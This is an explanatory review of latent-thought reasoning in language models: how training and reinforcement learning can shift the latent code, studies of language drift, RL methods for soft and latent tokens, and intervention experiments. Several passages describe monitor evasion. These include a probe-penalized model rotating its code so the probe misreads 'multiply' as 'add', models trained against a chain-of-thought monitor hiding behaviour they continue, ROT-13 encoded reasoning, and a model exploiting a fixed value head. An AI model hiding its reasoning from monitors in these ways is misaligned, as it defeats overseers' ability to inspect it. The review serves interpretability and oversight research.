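The word embeddings rotate with the latent thoughts, so the distance between a latent thought and a word stays the same, and the logit lens gives the same reading as before. Only a decoder saved before the rotation, such as a probe, is out of date.

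For the thoughts to move away from the words, T has to change the thoughts and leave the word embeddings where they are. That is harder because Coconut uses the same weights to read both. Changing how those weights read thoughts also changes how they read words, unless the thoughts use directions that words hardly use. Many such directions may be available, since the latent thoughts that Zhang and colleagues plotted lay far from the vocabulary.

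An experiment with very small transformers shows how shared weights can hold part of a code in place. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained several two-layer models to track nested brackets, all with the same frozen input and output weights, then took directions that changed one model's behaviour and added them to the hidden states of the others. The direction for nesting depth, which a frozen output layer read directly, worked almost equally well in every model. A direction for closing brackets, which lay mostly in the freely trained interior, did not transfer properly.

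Latent reasoning usually starts from a model trained on words, which also slows the drift away from token meanings. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* describes natural language as a possible local optimum, a solution that small changes would only make worse. A model has to produce text, so if it thought in concepts far from words, it would then have to translate them into words. This is a reason to expect some pull towards words, but mainly in the thoughts close to the output, and a model can learn to translate.

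Updates may also be too small to rotate the code much. A low-rank update changes a weight matrix in only a few independent directions. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (Fang and Marks, 2025) used rank-8 updates to teach a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. The logit lens could still recover the English words from the model's middle and later layers. These were ordinary hidden states, and the training did not change the embeddings or the output layer. Fang and Marks warn that low-rank training may have preserved the original representations, and that reinforcement learning could produce a code less closely tied to English.

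A low-rank update can move only a few directions, but its rank doesn't limit how far it moves them. The 60-degree rotation in the example takes place in a single plane, so it needs only a rank-2 change, even in a stream with thousands of dimensions. That change is enough to break a probe that reads that plane.

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model, usually the one from which reinforcement learning started:

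objective = average reward − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The penalty compares probabilities over output tokens, and a latent position outputs no token. *SLPO* (2026) notes that continuous transitions between hidden states don't come with log-probabilities. If the parts of the model that write and read the latent code change together, the probabilities of all later tokens stay the same, and so does the penalty. The penalty restrains the latent code only indirectly, by discouraging changes to shared weights that would also change the model's output.

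The derivation assumed that a later part of the model reads z, which isn't always true. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports interventions on a chess model with latent thoughts and finds no evidence that the model relied on their content, before or after reinforcement learning. If the model does not use its thoughts, they are even freer to change, because nothing else in the model has to change with them. But a decoder that tracks them then reveals little about how the model chooses its moves.

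### Agents whose English drifted

Researchers saw the same freedom in the 2010s, when they trained pairs of agents to solve tasks by talking to each other. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) built agents that bargained over books, hats and balls. The agents learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations and were then trained for reward. Updating both agents made their messages diverge from human language, so the researchers trained one agent against a frozen partner. They also made one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates.

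The derivation shows why a frozen reader helps hold the code in place. If R can't change, writing Tz instead of z preserves the answer only where RTz = Rz, so the writer can change the code only in ways that don't affect R's output. A model that reasons in latent thoughts normally has no frozen reader, because training updates the weights that write the thoughts together with the weights that read them.

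*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured the drift with a translation game. One agent translated French captions into English, and another translated that English into German. The reward was the log-probability that the second agent gave to the correct German caption, and it included no score for the English. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation (higher is better).

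| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the English-to-German agent | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with a reward for plausible English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with rewards for plausible English and for matching the picture | 23.65 | 27.87 |

The German improved while the English got worse. In one run, the agents came to use "punk" for "child". The word appeared in 15 of the 35 captions where the human English had "child", and the second agent correctly translated it as "Kind". No training data linked the two words. Anyone reading the English would have misunderstood the message, much as the old probe misreads the rotated vectors.

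A language model supplied the reward for plausible English, so the reward is fairly similar to a divergence penalty. It restored most of the fluency, but some words still changed meaning. Lee and colleagues saw no such changes once they also rewarded messages for matching the picture.

The agents did not need the drift to produce better German. Training only the second agent gave about three quarters of the improvement. Sullivan and Koller prove that limiting drift can reduce reward in theory, but in this game the pairs with extra rewards to limit drift did better than the pair without them.

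In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) repeated the game without the policy-gradient reinforcement learning that Lee and colleagues had used. Instead, they passed the gradient from the German loss back through the English message, which is closer to how Coconut learns its latent thoughts. The German score rose by 11.3 points and the English score fell by 10.2, so the drift does not depend on reinforcement learning.

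The remedy was to repeatedly train a copy of the agents on the task for a short time and then teach the original sender to imitate the copy's messages. This improved the German by 12.6 points and preserved the English. When ordinary training replaced this procedure partway through, the English began to deteriorate at once while the German kept improving, so starting close to English was not enough to keep the messages close to it under ordinary training.

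Lu and colleagues also used a simpler game, in which one agent describes an object's five properties and the other reconstructs them. Agents that began with random weights invented a code that matched almost none of the intended words. On new objects, these agents did only slightly worse than agents that had started with partial knowledge of the intended words, as the derivation would suggest.

The problem persists in larger models. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes that agents test one another's use of each term on shared events, rely only on the terms that pass, and repeat the tests later in case the meanings have drifted.

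### A code model that kept changing its neurons

The agents' messages were public, so their drift was easy to see. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) looked for a similar change inside a network whose behaviour had settled. It followed 169 elements of Python, such as the "for" loop, through two trillion tokens of pretraining in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model that writes computer code. For each element, Wilam identified the "carriers", the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly to it compared with the same word in other roles.

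For 16 of the elements, the grammar largely determines what comes next at certain positions. The model's loss at those positions typically stopped improving within the first 4% of training, but the carriers for all 169 elements were still changing at the last checkpoint. Wilam tested its method by inserting artificial cases of settling into the data. The method caught 99% of the abrupt cases, but it could miss gradual settling in the later part of training.

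The model depended on whichever neurons were carriers at the time. At the end of training, removing the current carriers raised the loss at those positions by 0.40 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of the loss) more than removing the same number of random neurons. Wilam also removed the neurons that had been carriers at the 4% mark, only 14% of which were still carriers. That raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing random ones, a difference that chance could explain. Linear probes identified the elements with a median accuracy of at least 99.8% at the three checkpoints where Wilam ran them. The information therefore stayed readable, but this result does not show that a probe from an earlier checkpoint could still have read it.

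Wilam considers five explanations and finds the most support for movement among equivalent implementations. Neurons that left the set carrying an element returned later 57% of the time, compared with 17% for similar neurons outside the set, but the whole set never came back. The changes also slowed, whereas purely random wandering would have continued at a steady pace. Wilam suggests that gradient noise moves the model around within a region of equivalent solutions that narrows over time.

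This was one pretraining run, with no reinforcement learning and no latent thoughts. The model was still learning other things, which also changed its weights. Wilam found slower change on a branch of training where the learning rate fell, but the training data changed at the same time.

McCann found a more literal rotation in Pythia-70m, a small language model, between a checkpoint about 2% of the way through pretraining and the final one. The decoder was a sparse autoencoder, a fitted dictionary that rebuilds each hidden state from a small number of features. The dictionary trained on the early checkpoint had an explained variance of −0.86 on the final one, which is worse than guessing the average vector every time. A single fitted rotation raised this to 0.73, compared with 0.91 for a dictionary trained on the final checkpoint. The rotation was about as large as turning every plane by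 44 degrees. Most of the damage was therefore due to a change of coordinates, though something else had changed too. McCann tested only one pair of checkpoints at one layer, and they were almost a whole pretraining run apart, so a short period of reinforcement learning could have a much smaller effect.

### Three causes of drift

Undirected movement among equivalent codes is the best-supported cause, with evidence from Wilam's neurons and McCann's rotation. Sullivan and Koller also found that separate reinforcement learning runs, starting from the same model and using the same data, drifted towards different ways of writing, as we would expect if the choice among codes were arbitrary. These results come from ordinary hidden states and written text, so we can only infer that the same cause affects latent thoughts. Where it does, the content remains in the vectors, and a newly fitted probe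 should recover it.

Rewarding the answer doesn't push the model to keep details that the answer doesn't need, and penalizing each step pushes it to pack more into every step. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, lists length penalties among the likely causes of unreadable written reasoning. *LanteRn* (2026) applies outcome rewards to latent thoughts about images, to test the hypothesis that the thoughts will shift from recording what a picture looks like to representing what the task requires.

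The evidence that efficiency causes drift is mixed. Some agents in other games dropped redundant grammar, shortening "is it a cat?" to "is cat?". But in Lee and colleagues' translation game, messages grew longer, repeating the same words, until the experimenters capped their length. Efficiency seems to explain drift only where length or capacity is constrained. It can also cause changes that no new decoder can reverse. If a task no longer requires the model to distinguish addition from multiplication, the model can use one vector for both, and a decoder can't tell from that vector which operation it represents.

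A reward that depends on what a decoder reports, by contrast, favours some equivalent codes over others. Suppose developers penalize every thought that the probe in the example labels "multiply". Rotating the code by 270 degrees makes the probe report "add" for both operations. The model still multiplies and gives the same answers, but it is no longer penalized. Schulz reviews similar results from experiments on written reasoning, in which models trained against a monitor stopped mentioning the unwanted behaviour but continued it.

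*Beyond Imitation* (2026) uses such a reward for a benign purpose. It decodes latent thoughts during reinforcement learning and rewards the model when the decoded steps are consistent with one another. This may help keep the thoughts coherent, but the reward depends on the decoder's output, which may not match how the model uses the thoughts. Training on outcomes alone can't create this pressure to make the decoded steps consistent, because the reward doesn't depend on what a decoder would output.

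## How reinforcement learning reaches the latent vectors

Outcome rewards leave a latent code free to move, but they can move it only if the training signal reaches the latent thoughts. In written reasoning, the signal reaches the thoughts through token probabilities, which GRPO raises or lowers according to each attempt's advantage.

The model computes a Coconut-style thought deterministically from the question and the earlier thoughts, so the thought has no probability for reinforcement learning to raise or lower. Repeated attempts at a question also go through identical thoughts. If the model then almost always picks the likeliest token in its answer, the answers tend to be identical too. When they are, every advantage is zero and GRPO has no learning signal.

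If the model samples its answers with more randomness, some will be right and others wrong, and GRPO can compare them. The gradient then runs from the answer tokens back through the latent thoughts to the weights that produced those thoughts. It can indicate small changes to the thoughts, but every attempt at a question uses the same ones.

### GRPO on a Coconut model

In *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs*, Özeren and Assenmacher (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with Coconut on 300,000 solved word problems, then with GRPO on 10,000 other mathematics problems. The model had six latent thoughts, which they left out of the GRPO loss because that loss needs token probabilities.

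The training lowered the chance of at least one right answer in four attempts from 29.9% to 24.1% on GSM8K, a standard set of elementary math word problems. On the harder MATH500, it raised single-attempt accuracy only from 8.5% to 9.2%. GRPO on a version that reasoned in words raised single-attempt accuracy from 62.6% to 72.6% on GSM8K and from 22.0% to 38.7% on MATH500.

Özeren and Assenmacher suggest that GRPO had no intermediate tokens to reinforce, and that a model with a fixed number of thoughts can't learn to reason for longer. The difficulty of the problems may also have contributed, because a model that solves fewer than one in ten MATH500 problems will often fail every attempt in a group, leaving no correct answers to reinforce.

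Özeren and Assenmacher also tried to train the latent thoughts directly. They fitted a value head, a linear layer that predicts from each thought whether the answer will be right, and then updated the model to raise the predicted score. Training was unstable when the head and the model both kept changing. With the head frozen, the loss fell steadily but accuracy did not improve. They attribute this to the head becoming less accurate as the model changed, and to the model exploiting the head's fixed scores. The value head is in effect a probe on latent thoughts, so if they are right, continued training made this decoder out of date.

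### Adding noise to mixtures of words

Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, supply the missing randomness by adding Gaussian noise to soft tokens. If zₜ is the weighted average of word embeddings at position t, the model's next input is

z̃ₜ = zₜ + σ · noise

The noisy vector z̃ₜ is a random draw, so it has a likelihood:

log π(z̃ₜ) = −‖z̃ₜ − zₜ‖² / (2σ²) + constant

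Suppose one coordinate of the average is 0.20 and the noise raises it to 0.25. The update moves the average towards 0.25 if the attempt succeeds and away from 0.25 if it fails. The gradient passes through the word probabilities that determine the average and into the model's weights.

The experiments used Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and trained them without written solutions. After soft training on GSM8K, the smaller Llama model solved 77.2% of the test problems on the first attempt, compared with 75.9% after the same training with ordinary tokens. With 32 attempts per problem, the figures were 97.9% and 94.1%, compared with 96.8% for the original model, so soft training mainly avoided the loss of variety that ordinary training caused. A variant that added noise to the embedding of a single word did about as well, which suggests that the noise matters more than mixing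 embeddings.

The trained models generally did best when they reasoned in ordinary words at test time. If training had moved the code far from word meanings, switching back to words should have hurt performance. This is indirect evidence that the code stayed close to word meanings.

*SofT-GRPO* objects that different mixtures can produce the same vector, so a likelihood for the vector can't show which word's probability deserves the credit. The Gaussian formula is still a valid likelihood for the vector, which is all that the next step receives. But the alternative in *SofT-GRPO* does give each word its own credit, by adding noise to the words' scores before mixing them:

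gᵢ = log pᵢ + εᵢ

yᵢ = exp(gᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ/τ)

z = Σᵢ yᵢ eᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of word i, eᵢ its embedding and yᵢ its weight in the mixture. The noise εᵢ comes from a Gumbel distribution so that word i gets the highest noisy score with probability exactly pᵢ, as in ordinary sampling. The temperature τ controls how evenly the words mix. The method uses τ = 0.1 and mixes at most the five most likely words. If the top two noisy scores differ by 0.5, the leading word gets over 99% of their combined weight, so most thoughts should lie close to a single word's embedding.

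In this method, the likelihood belongs to the noisy scores. During the update, the method keeps the recorded scores gᵢ and inserts the current model's probabilities:

log π(g) = Σᵢ [−(gᵢ − log pᵢ) − exp(−(gᵢ − log pᵢ))]

The gradient reaches the probability of every word in the mixture. Across three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, average accuracy on single attempts was 0.13 percentage points higher than with GRPO on reasoning written in words. With 32 attempts per problem, the advantage was 2.19 points.

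Training collapsed when the experimenters raised τ to 0.25 or removed a cutoff that excludes the least likely words. At τ = 0.25, a lead of 0.5 gives the leading word only 88% of the weight. *SofT-GRPO* attributes the collapse to inputs outside the embedding space used in pretraining. Every mixture still lies in the convex hull of the embeddings, though, so the model can evidently reason in only part of the hull. The paper acknowledges that models can't interpret all points in the hull equally well.

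### Three corrections in Latent-GRPO

*Latent-GRPO* (2026) builds on this method and tries to fix its instability. Its models first learn latent reasoning from written solutions, representing each thought as a mixture of the ten most likely tokens. The noise then produces mixtures that this training may not have covered. Each mixture feeds into the next step, so an early deviation can grow until the model's output becomes chaotic and never ends.

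The paper counts an attempt as invalid if it doesn't stop within a length limit, which is 128 tokens for the smaller model and 4,096 for the larger. This is a rough proxy for whether the thoughts are still in the valid region, since a sound solution that runs too long would be counted as invalid, and short nonsense would be counted as valid. The paper has no geometric test for this.

The first correction leaves out invalid attempts when calculating advantages. Suppose one of four attempts is right, one is wrong and two never end. Ordinary GRPO treats the endless attempts as wrong and assigns advantages of +1.73 to the right attempt and −0.58 to each of the others. With the correction, the right attempt gets +1, the wrong one −1 and the endless ones 0. This keeps invalid attempts from affecting the comparison between valid ones, but it doesn't directly train the model to avoid endless attempts.

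The second correction changes the noise. For an attempt with advantage A, the gradient with respect to log pᵢ is approximately

A (1 − exp(−Δᵢ)), where Δᵢ = gᵢ − log pᵢ

Before the first update, Δᵢ is just the noise. A successful attempt pushes the word's log-probability up with a strength of 0.39A if Δᵢ is +0.5, but down with a strength of 0.65A if it is −0.5. Gumbel noise is negative about 37% of the time, so training on successful attempts often makes the words they used less likely.

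*Latent-GRPO* treats this as a mismatch between the reward and the update. In principle it isn't an error, because when negative noise lowers a word's score below the model's own, a success is weak evidence for the lower score. But shifting all ten scores by the same amount affects the gradient without changing the mixture, which makes training noisier.

The method clips the noise to between −1.5 and 3, then adds slightly more than 1.5 to make every value positive. The added constant does not change the mixture. Updates now push the log-probabilities of all ten words up after a successful attempt and down after a failed one. If repeated updates move a probability past its target, the method flips the gradient to keep the update direction the same. The paper therefore calls the resulting formula a surrogate, not an exact probability density.

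The third correction addresses averaging between correct solutions. One correct solution to the crossword and sudoku problem might begin with 3 × 10 and another with 5 × 8. A model that reasons in words can make both openings more likely and still pick one each time. A latent model has to produce a single vector, and a compromise between the two openings may not lead to any solution. The risk is greatest at the first thought, where all attempts start from the same question. So when several attempts succeed, *Latent-GRPO* updates the first thought only towards the successful attempt with the highest average log-likelihood. It uses all the successful attempts to update later thoughts.

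The table shows average single-attempt accuracy, in percent. The easier set has four collections of word problems, and the harder set has MATH500, two years of the AIME mathematics competition and a science test.

| Training | Llama, 1 billion parameters, easier set | Qwen, 7 billion parameters, harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Words, supervised only | 52.70 | 29.91 |
| Words, with GRPO | 57.98 | 37.45 |
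| Latent, supervised only | 50.46 | 26.95 |
| Latent, with *SofT-GRPO* | 50.73 | 24.38 |
| Latent, with *Latent-GRPO* | 58.32 | 41.72 |

On the harder set, the latent model's reasoning was also 3.3 times shorter than the reasoning of the model trained with GRPO in words, although the latent model did slightly worse on the science test. Training collapsed when ordinary noise was restored. Without the special treatment of the first thought, the model still improved on the easier problems, but training on the harder ones became severely unstable. This instability is some evidence that one thought can't easily hold several candidate steps, at least in these models.

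### Training free vectors

*Dropout-GRPO* (Jung, 2026) perturbs the network, because Coconut's thoughts are not mixtures and so have no word weights to perturb. It uses dropout, switching off each unit at random with a probability of 10%. For each attempt, it draws one pattern of switched-off units, called a mask, and keeps it through all six latent steps, so the thoughts differ between attempts.

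The probability of a mask doesn't depend on the model's weights, so training can change only the likelihood of the answer tokens. For the update, the method recreates each mask from a stored random seed and recomputes the thoughts. The gradient then passes from the answer tokens back through the thoughts to the weights.

In a Coconut version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 27.29% to 29.01%. When the attempts were identical, GRPO left accuracy at 27.29%. The gain is small compared with the accuracy lost in Coconut training, since the original model scored 62.47%. Some of the gain may come from practice on similar questions, because the reinforcement learning data included GSM8K-hard, which consists of GSM8K's test questions with larger numbers. But accuracy also rose by three points on MultiArith, a separate set of word problems.

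*LanteRn* applies GRPO to a 3-billion-parameter model that alternates text with blocks of eight latent vectors representing image content. Supervised training first moves these vectors towards the vision encoder's features for the relevant part of the image. The reinforcement learning stage removes this training objective and rewards correct answers and the use of latent blocks. The model samples only the text tokens, and only those tokens have a likelihood.

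GRPO compares each token's probability under the updated model with its probability when the model made the attempt. According to the paper, even small weight updates can make the latent vectors drift significantly, which would distort this comparison. Its method therefore records the vectors from each attempt and feeds them back into the model during the update.

The paper states that gradients still reach the weights that produce the vectors. But a recorded vector is a constant, so no gradient can pass through it to the computation that produced it. Unless the implementation gets around this, the training signal reaches the vectors only indirectly, because the same weights produce both the vectors and the text.

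Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on judging relative positions from 0.68 to 0.81, the same score as the original model. On locating objects, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.54, compared with 0.47 for a text-only model trained the same way. *LanteRn* takes such gains as support for its hypothesis that the vectors shift from representing appearance to representing what the task needs. Benchmark scores can't establish that shift, and the paper calls for further ablations.

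Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026), in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, criticize methods that explore only the text. In their image model, a separate module predicts a vector of length one, adds Gaussian noise and rescales the sum to length one. They score this sampled vector with the same kind of Gaussian formula that Butt and colleagues use, so training moves the predicted direction towards the sampled one after a success.

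### How much room each method leaves

A vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of embeddings in a space of a few thousand dimensions, so their span, the set of all their weighted sums, is normally the whole space. A mixture stays within their convex hull, the set of weighted sums whose weights are nonnegative and add up to one.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, "add" is at (1, 0) and "multiply" is at (0, 1), so every mixture of the two words lies on the line segment between them. A mixture code can't rotate freely, because rotating it by 60 degrees would move "multiply" to (−0.87, 0.50), which is off that segment. Training could still swap the two words' meanings, and the logit lens would then show real words with the wrong meanings.

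A mixture of five given words has four independent weights, while a free vector can vary in thousands of dimensions. Mixtures also come with a distribution over words, so training can directly penalize thoughts that depart from a reference model. The limits in the table are based on how each method works, not on measurements of drift.

| Method | Where a thought can lie | What the reference penalty covers |
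|---|---|---|
| Butt and colleagues | Mixtures of any words, plus random noise during training | No penalty in the loss |
| *SofT-GRPO* | Mixtures of up to five words | Thoughts and answer |
| *Latent-GRPO* | Mixtures of ten words | Thoughts and answer |
| Jung | Anywhere the last layer can reach | Answer only |
| *LanteRn* | Anywhere the last layer can reach | Text only |
| Zhu and colleagues | Any direction, at a fixed length | Not the thoughts |

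Butt and colleagues add random noise that takes the vectors outside the hull, but the noise changes with every attempt, so it can't become part of a stable code. Zhu and colleagues' method allows any rotation of the code, which shows that giving thoughts a likelihood is not enough to tie them to words. Jung's method also leaves the code free to rotate, and it replaces the reference model every 500 steps, so even the penalty's indirect restraint shifts during training.

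How far the code drifts also depends on how strongly training changes the model. Among the text models covered here, mixtures of ten words gained the most over supervised latent training, almost 15 points, while the free Coconut vectors gained less than two points on GSM8K. Small drift in today's Coconut models after reinforcement learning could therefore be due to a weak training signal, and a stronger method might move their code much further.

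## What happens to latent thoughts as training continues

Further training can make a latent thought harder to interpret in three ways. The code can change, so that a different vector stands for the same content. The model can stop using the thought, although the vector still contains the content. Or the content can disappear from the vector.

In the earlier example, (1, 0) stands for "add" and (0, 1) for "multiply". If training rotates both vectors by 60 degrees and the rest of the model adjusts, the code has moved. If the vectors stay where they are but the model now works out the operation from the question, the thoughts are unused. If training turns both vectors into (0.7, 0.7), the content is lost.

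Telling these cases apart requires an old decoder, a newly fitted decoder, and an intervention that replaces the "add" thought with the "multiply" thought. The table shows the expected results.

| Change | Old decoder | New decoder | Swapping the thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code moved | Fails | Works | Changes the answer |
| Thoughts unused | Works | Works | No effect |
| Content lost | Fails | Fails | No effect |

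Real models can mix these cases; for example, a code that the model doesn't use is also free to move. Studies that follow latent thoughts across checkpoints have mostly relied on interventions, so they are better evidence of whether the model uses its thoughts than of whether the code has moved.

### Higher accuracy, lower responsiveness

The most detailed study of this kind uses supervised training without reinforcement learning. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) trained versions of GPT-2 on ProsQA and tested them after every epoch (one pass through the training data). A ProsQA puzzle lists facts of the form "every X is a Y" and asks which of two categories something belongs to.

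For each test puzzle, they tried to change one fact so that the path led to the other category. A search program confirmed that the original answer was now unreachable and the other one reachable. This worked for 405 of the 500 puzzles. The remaining 95 had alternative routes, so no single edit could change the answer. Their main measure is counterfactual responsiveness:

CFR = P(new answer on the edited puzzle | right answer on the original)

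A model that follows the path should score close to 1, and a model that ignores the edit should score close to 0.

Every five epochs, training replaced one more of the Coconut model's written steps with a latent thought, up to six thoughts. Between epochs 11 and 20, when the model had two and then three thoughts, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6% while responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Most of the fall came in the epoch that introduced the third thought. Two more runs with different random seeds showed the same drop.

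At epoch 48, the model answered 96.8% of puzzles correctly after an edit that left the answer unchanged, but only 20.9% after an edit that changed it. A model that ignored every edit would show the same pattern. The puzzles also seem to have a shortcut, because a model trained to answer without any reasoning got about 80% of the original puzzles right with a responsiveness of 0.3%. A model that reasoned in words was less accurate, at 75.6%, but far more responsive, at 72.5%.

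CODI, by contrast, used six latent thoughts from the start. Its responsiveness was zero after the first epoch, below 1% until epoch 18, and 3.8% at the checkpoint with the best validation score. The final checkpoints alone show that both models are unresponsive, but not that Coconut lost an ability CODI never had. The same contrast appeared in Llama-3.2-1B, where Coconut's responsiveness fell by 42.3 percentage points over the same two stages.

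### Whether the model had been using its thoughts

Responsiveness depends only on the answers, so Jin and colleagues also replaced all the latent thoughts with random vectors of the same length. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, this changed 13.9% of the answers at epoch 6 and none at epoch 48.

On 68 puzzles, the model stopped following the edit when the third thought was added. Noise had typically cut the model's preference for its chosen answer on the edited versions of these puzzles by 1.71 nats. One epoch later the effect was 0.58 nats, and by epoch 48 it was 0.20. But the effect also shrank on puzzles where the model still followed the edit at epoch 48, so declining use of the thoughts can't fully explain why the model stopped following the edit on the 68.

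Coconut's latent thoughts never fully took over the role of its written steps, so it would be too strong to say that the model first relied on them and then abandoned them. At epoch 15, when the model still followed most edits to the puzzles, noise in the thoughts changed only 6.5% of its answers, and swapping thoughts between the original and edited versions of a puzzle changed almost none. Every puzzle needed at least three steps and the model had only two thoughts, so it was still writing at least one step in words. Much of its responsiveness to edits probably came from those words.

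### Opposite trends on the same problems

Next, Jin and colleagues trained separate Coconut models on two versions of the GSM8K word problems. One model had to produce a number, and the other had to choose between the right number and a wrong one. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed when the researchers replaced all the latent thoughts.

| Replacement | Open-ended, epoch 4 | Open-ended, epoch 25 | Two choices, epoch 4 | Two choices, epoch 25 |
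|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 64.1 | 87.4 | 31.6 | 10.1 |
| Thoughts from another question | 88.7 | 93.2 | 33.3 | 11.3 |

The levels aren't comparable because a disturbed model can produce many different numbers when the answer is a number, but has only one other option when it chooses between two. This doesn't explain why the trends go in opposite directions. Having two options may let the model use cues that make the calculation unnecessary, which would also fit the ProsQA results. Jin and colleagues don't attribute the difference to the format alone, since the two models also started from different checkpoints.

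A model's accuracy was a poor guide to whether it used its latent thoughts. Coconut was more accurate than written reasoning on the two-choice problems (86.8% vs. 82.8%) but less accurate on the open-ended ones (35.6% vs. 44.6%). Yet on the two-choice problems, replacing its latent thoughts with zeros corrected 18% of its wrong answers.

### Restoring some of the lost responsiveness

Jin and colleagues tested whether longer training or the third thought caused the drop by keeping a model at two thoughts for six extra epochs. Responsiveness stayed between 64% and 69% during those epochs, then fell to 44% in the first epoch with three thoughts. The drop therefore came with replacing written steps rather than with longer training.

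When Coconut replaces a written step with a latent thought, it also removes that step's training target. One remedy is to train the thought to predict a word from the missing step through the output layer. If the step was "every cat is a mammal", the thought is trained to predict the first token of "mammal". Another remedy, replay, puts about 30% of the training examples in an earlier format that keeps at least one step in words.

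The table gives accuracy and responsiveness at the end of training, in percent. In the mixed format, the model uses two latent thoughts and then continues in words.

| Training | Accuracy, latent | Responsiveness, latent | Accuracy, mixed | Responsiveness, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.6 | 10.1 | 89.5 | 10.1 |
| Word targets | 95.6 | 29.6 | 84.6 | 27.4 |
| Replay | 91.7 | 9.3 | 83.6 | 53.2 |
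| Both | 95.8 | 28.2 | 88.0 | 55.5 |

Word targets nearly tripled responsiveness in the latent format and also raised accuracy, but the model still failed to follow about seven in ten edits. Replay helped only when the model could write some steps in words. Jin and colleagues call these runs a proof of concept because they cover one small model and one task.

### A chess model before and after reinforcement learning

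*The Weight of Silence* applies the same interventions to one model before and after outcome reinforcement learning. The model, a version of Qwen3-14B, first learned to explain a chess position in five written sections before choosing a move. Supervised latent training then replaced the first two sections with four latent thoughts.

GRPO then rewarded only the result. An illegal move or a false claim of checkmate scored −1. A legal move scored

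exp(−loss / 120)

where the loss is how much worse the move is than the best one found by the chess engine Stockfish, in hundredths of a pawn. A move that costs half a pawn scores about 0.66.

After 150 training steps, the share of legal moves on 100 test positions rose from 48% to 61%, and false checkmate claims dropped from 19 to zero. But the model did not become a stronger player, choosing Stockfish's preferred move 10% of the time before reinforcement learning and 9% afterwards.

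The table lists the experiment's six conditions and the percentage of legal moves in each. The "average vector" came from other boards. In the padded condition, filler tokens replaced the thoughts to keep the sequence the same length.

| Thoughts | Before, 100 positions | After, 100 positions | After, 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 48 | 58 | 56.7 |
| Average vector | 48 | 58 | 56.5 |
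| Random noise | 48 | 60 | 55.5 |
| Removed | 44 | 57 | 54.7 |
| Removed and padded | 39 | 53 | 46.1 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 | 11.3 |

The unchanged model scored 58% here instead of 61% because of small numerical differences between runs. At both checkpoints, an average vector or random noise worked about as well as the real thoughts, so there is no sign that legal play depended on their content.

The paper concludes that reinforcement learning made the model more robust to disruption. With zeros, the model kept 16% of its legal moves after reinforcement learning and only 2% before. This was the only condition in which chance could not easily explain the difference in the share kept. But the model lost 49 legal moves with zeros after reinforcement learning and 47 before, so it became more robust only relative to each checkpoint's starting level. The paper covers only one training run.

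The model may have been able to do without its latent thoughts because it still wrote three sections of analysis before each move. When supervised training replaced another section, bringing the total replaced to three, the share of legal moves fell to 19%, and the experimenter stopped there. A chess model with no written analysis might depend more on its latent thoughts, if one could be made to work.

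### Whether the thoughts described the board

The chess model's latent thoughts were almost the same for every board, with an average cosine similarity across boards of 0.992 both before and after reinforcement learning. *The Weight of Silence* infers that the thoughts had become a fixed scaffold during supervised training and that reinforcement learning did not change them.

Thoughts with a cosine similarity this high could still carry useful content. The vectors (16, 1) and (16, −1) also have a cosine similarity of 0.992, but they can be distinguished perfectly by their second coordinates. Subtracting the average thought before comparing boards would be a better test.

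The paper also reports results from a Jacobian lens, which uses a fitted linear map to estimate which words a hidden state will later lead to. On written chess analysis, the lens identified the next piece to be mentioned about 94% of the time, but on latent thoughts it returned mostly incoherent text. This makes it less likely that the thoughts describe the board the way written analysis does. They could still describe it in another code, which a probe trained directly on the thoughts might detect.

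The unchanged similarity also does not show that the code stayed in place, because this measure, like CKA, is unaffected when all the thoughts rotate together. The weight changes were concentrated in about 2.5 directions per matrix on average, which is compatible with such a rotation.

If the thoughts did lose information about the board, they probably lost it before reinforcement learning. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* describes a similar loss in Coconut, whose thoughts for different problems converged to nearly identical points after two reasoning steps. That convergence happens over the reasoning steps of a single trained model, so it doesn't show what further training would do.

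### A mathematics model that chooses when to use latent thoughts

*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) also compares a model before and after GRPO. The model, a version of Qwen3-8B, writes most of its reasoning in words but can emit a marker that starts a block of Coconut-style thoughts. After GRPO, it used these blocks on 58% of MATH-500 problems, down from 81%, even though the reward included a bonus for correct answers that used them. Accuracy on the problems where it used them rose from 66.7% to 79.3%, but some of that increase could come from the model using them on easier problems after GRPO.

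Yang and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary hidden states from the last layer to predict whether the model was about to start a latent block. Its accuracy was 91.9% before GRPO and 88.4% afterwards. The probe predicts when the model will switch to latent thoughts, not what those thoughts contain. Yang and colleagues don't report how the probe trained before GRPO performed on the model after GRPO.

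They intervened on problems that the model had solved with the help of latent thoughts. Replacing the thoughts with zeros cut accuracy from 100% to 33.3%, skipping them cut it to 81.0%, and replacing them with random vectors of the same length cut it to 90.5%. They conclude that the latent step plays a specific and important role. *The Weight of Silence* takes a similar ordering of results in chess as evidence that the content of the thoughts doesn't matter.

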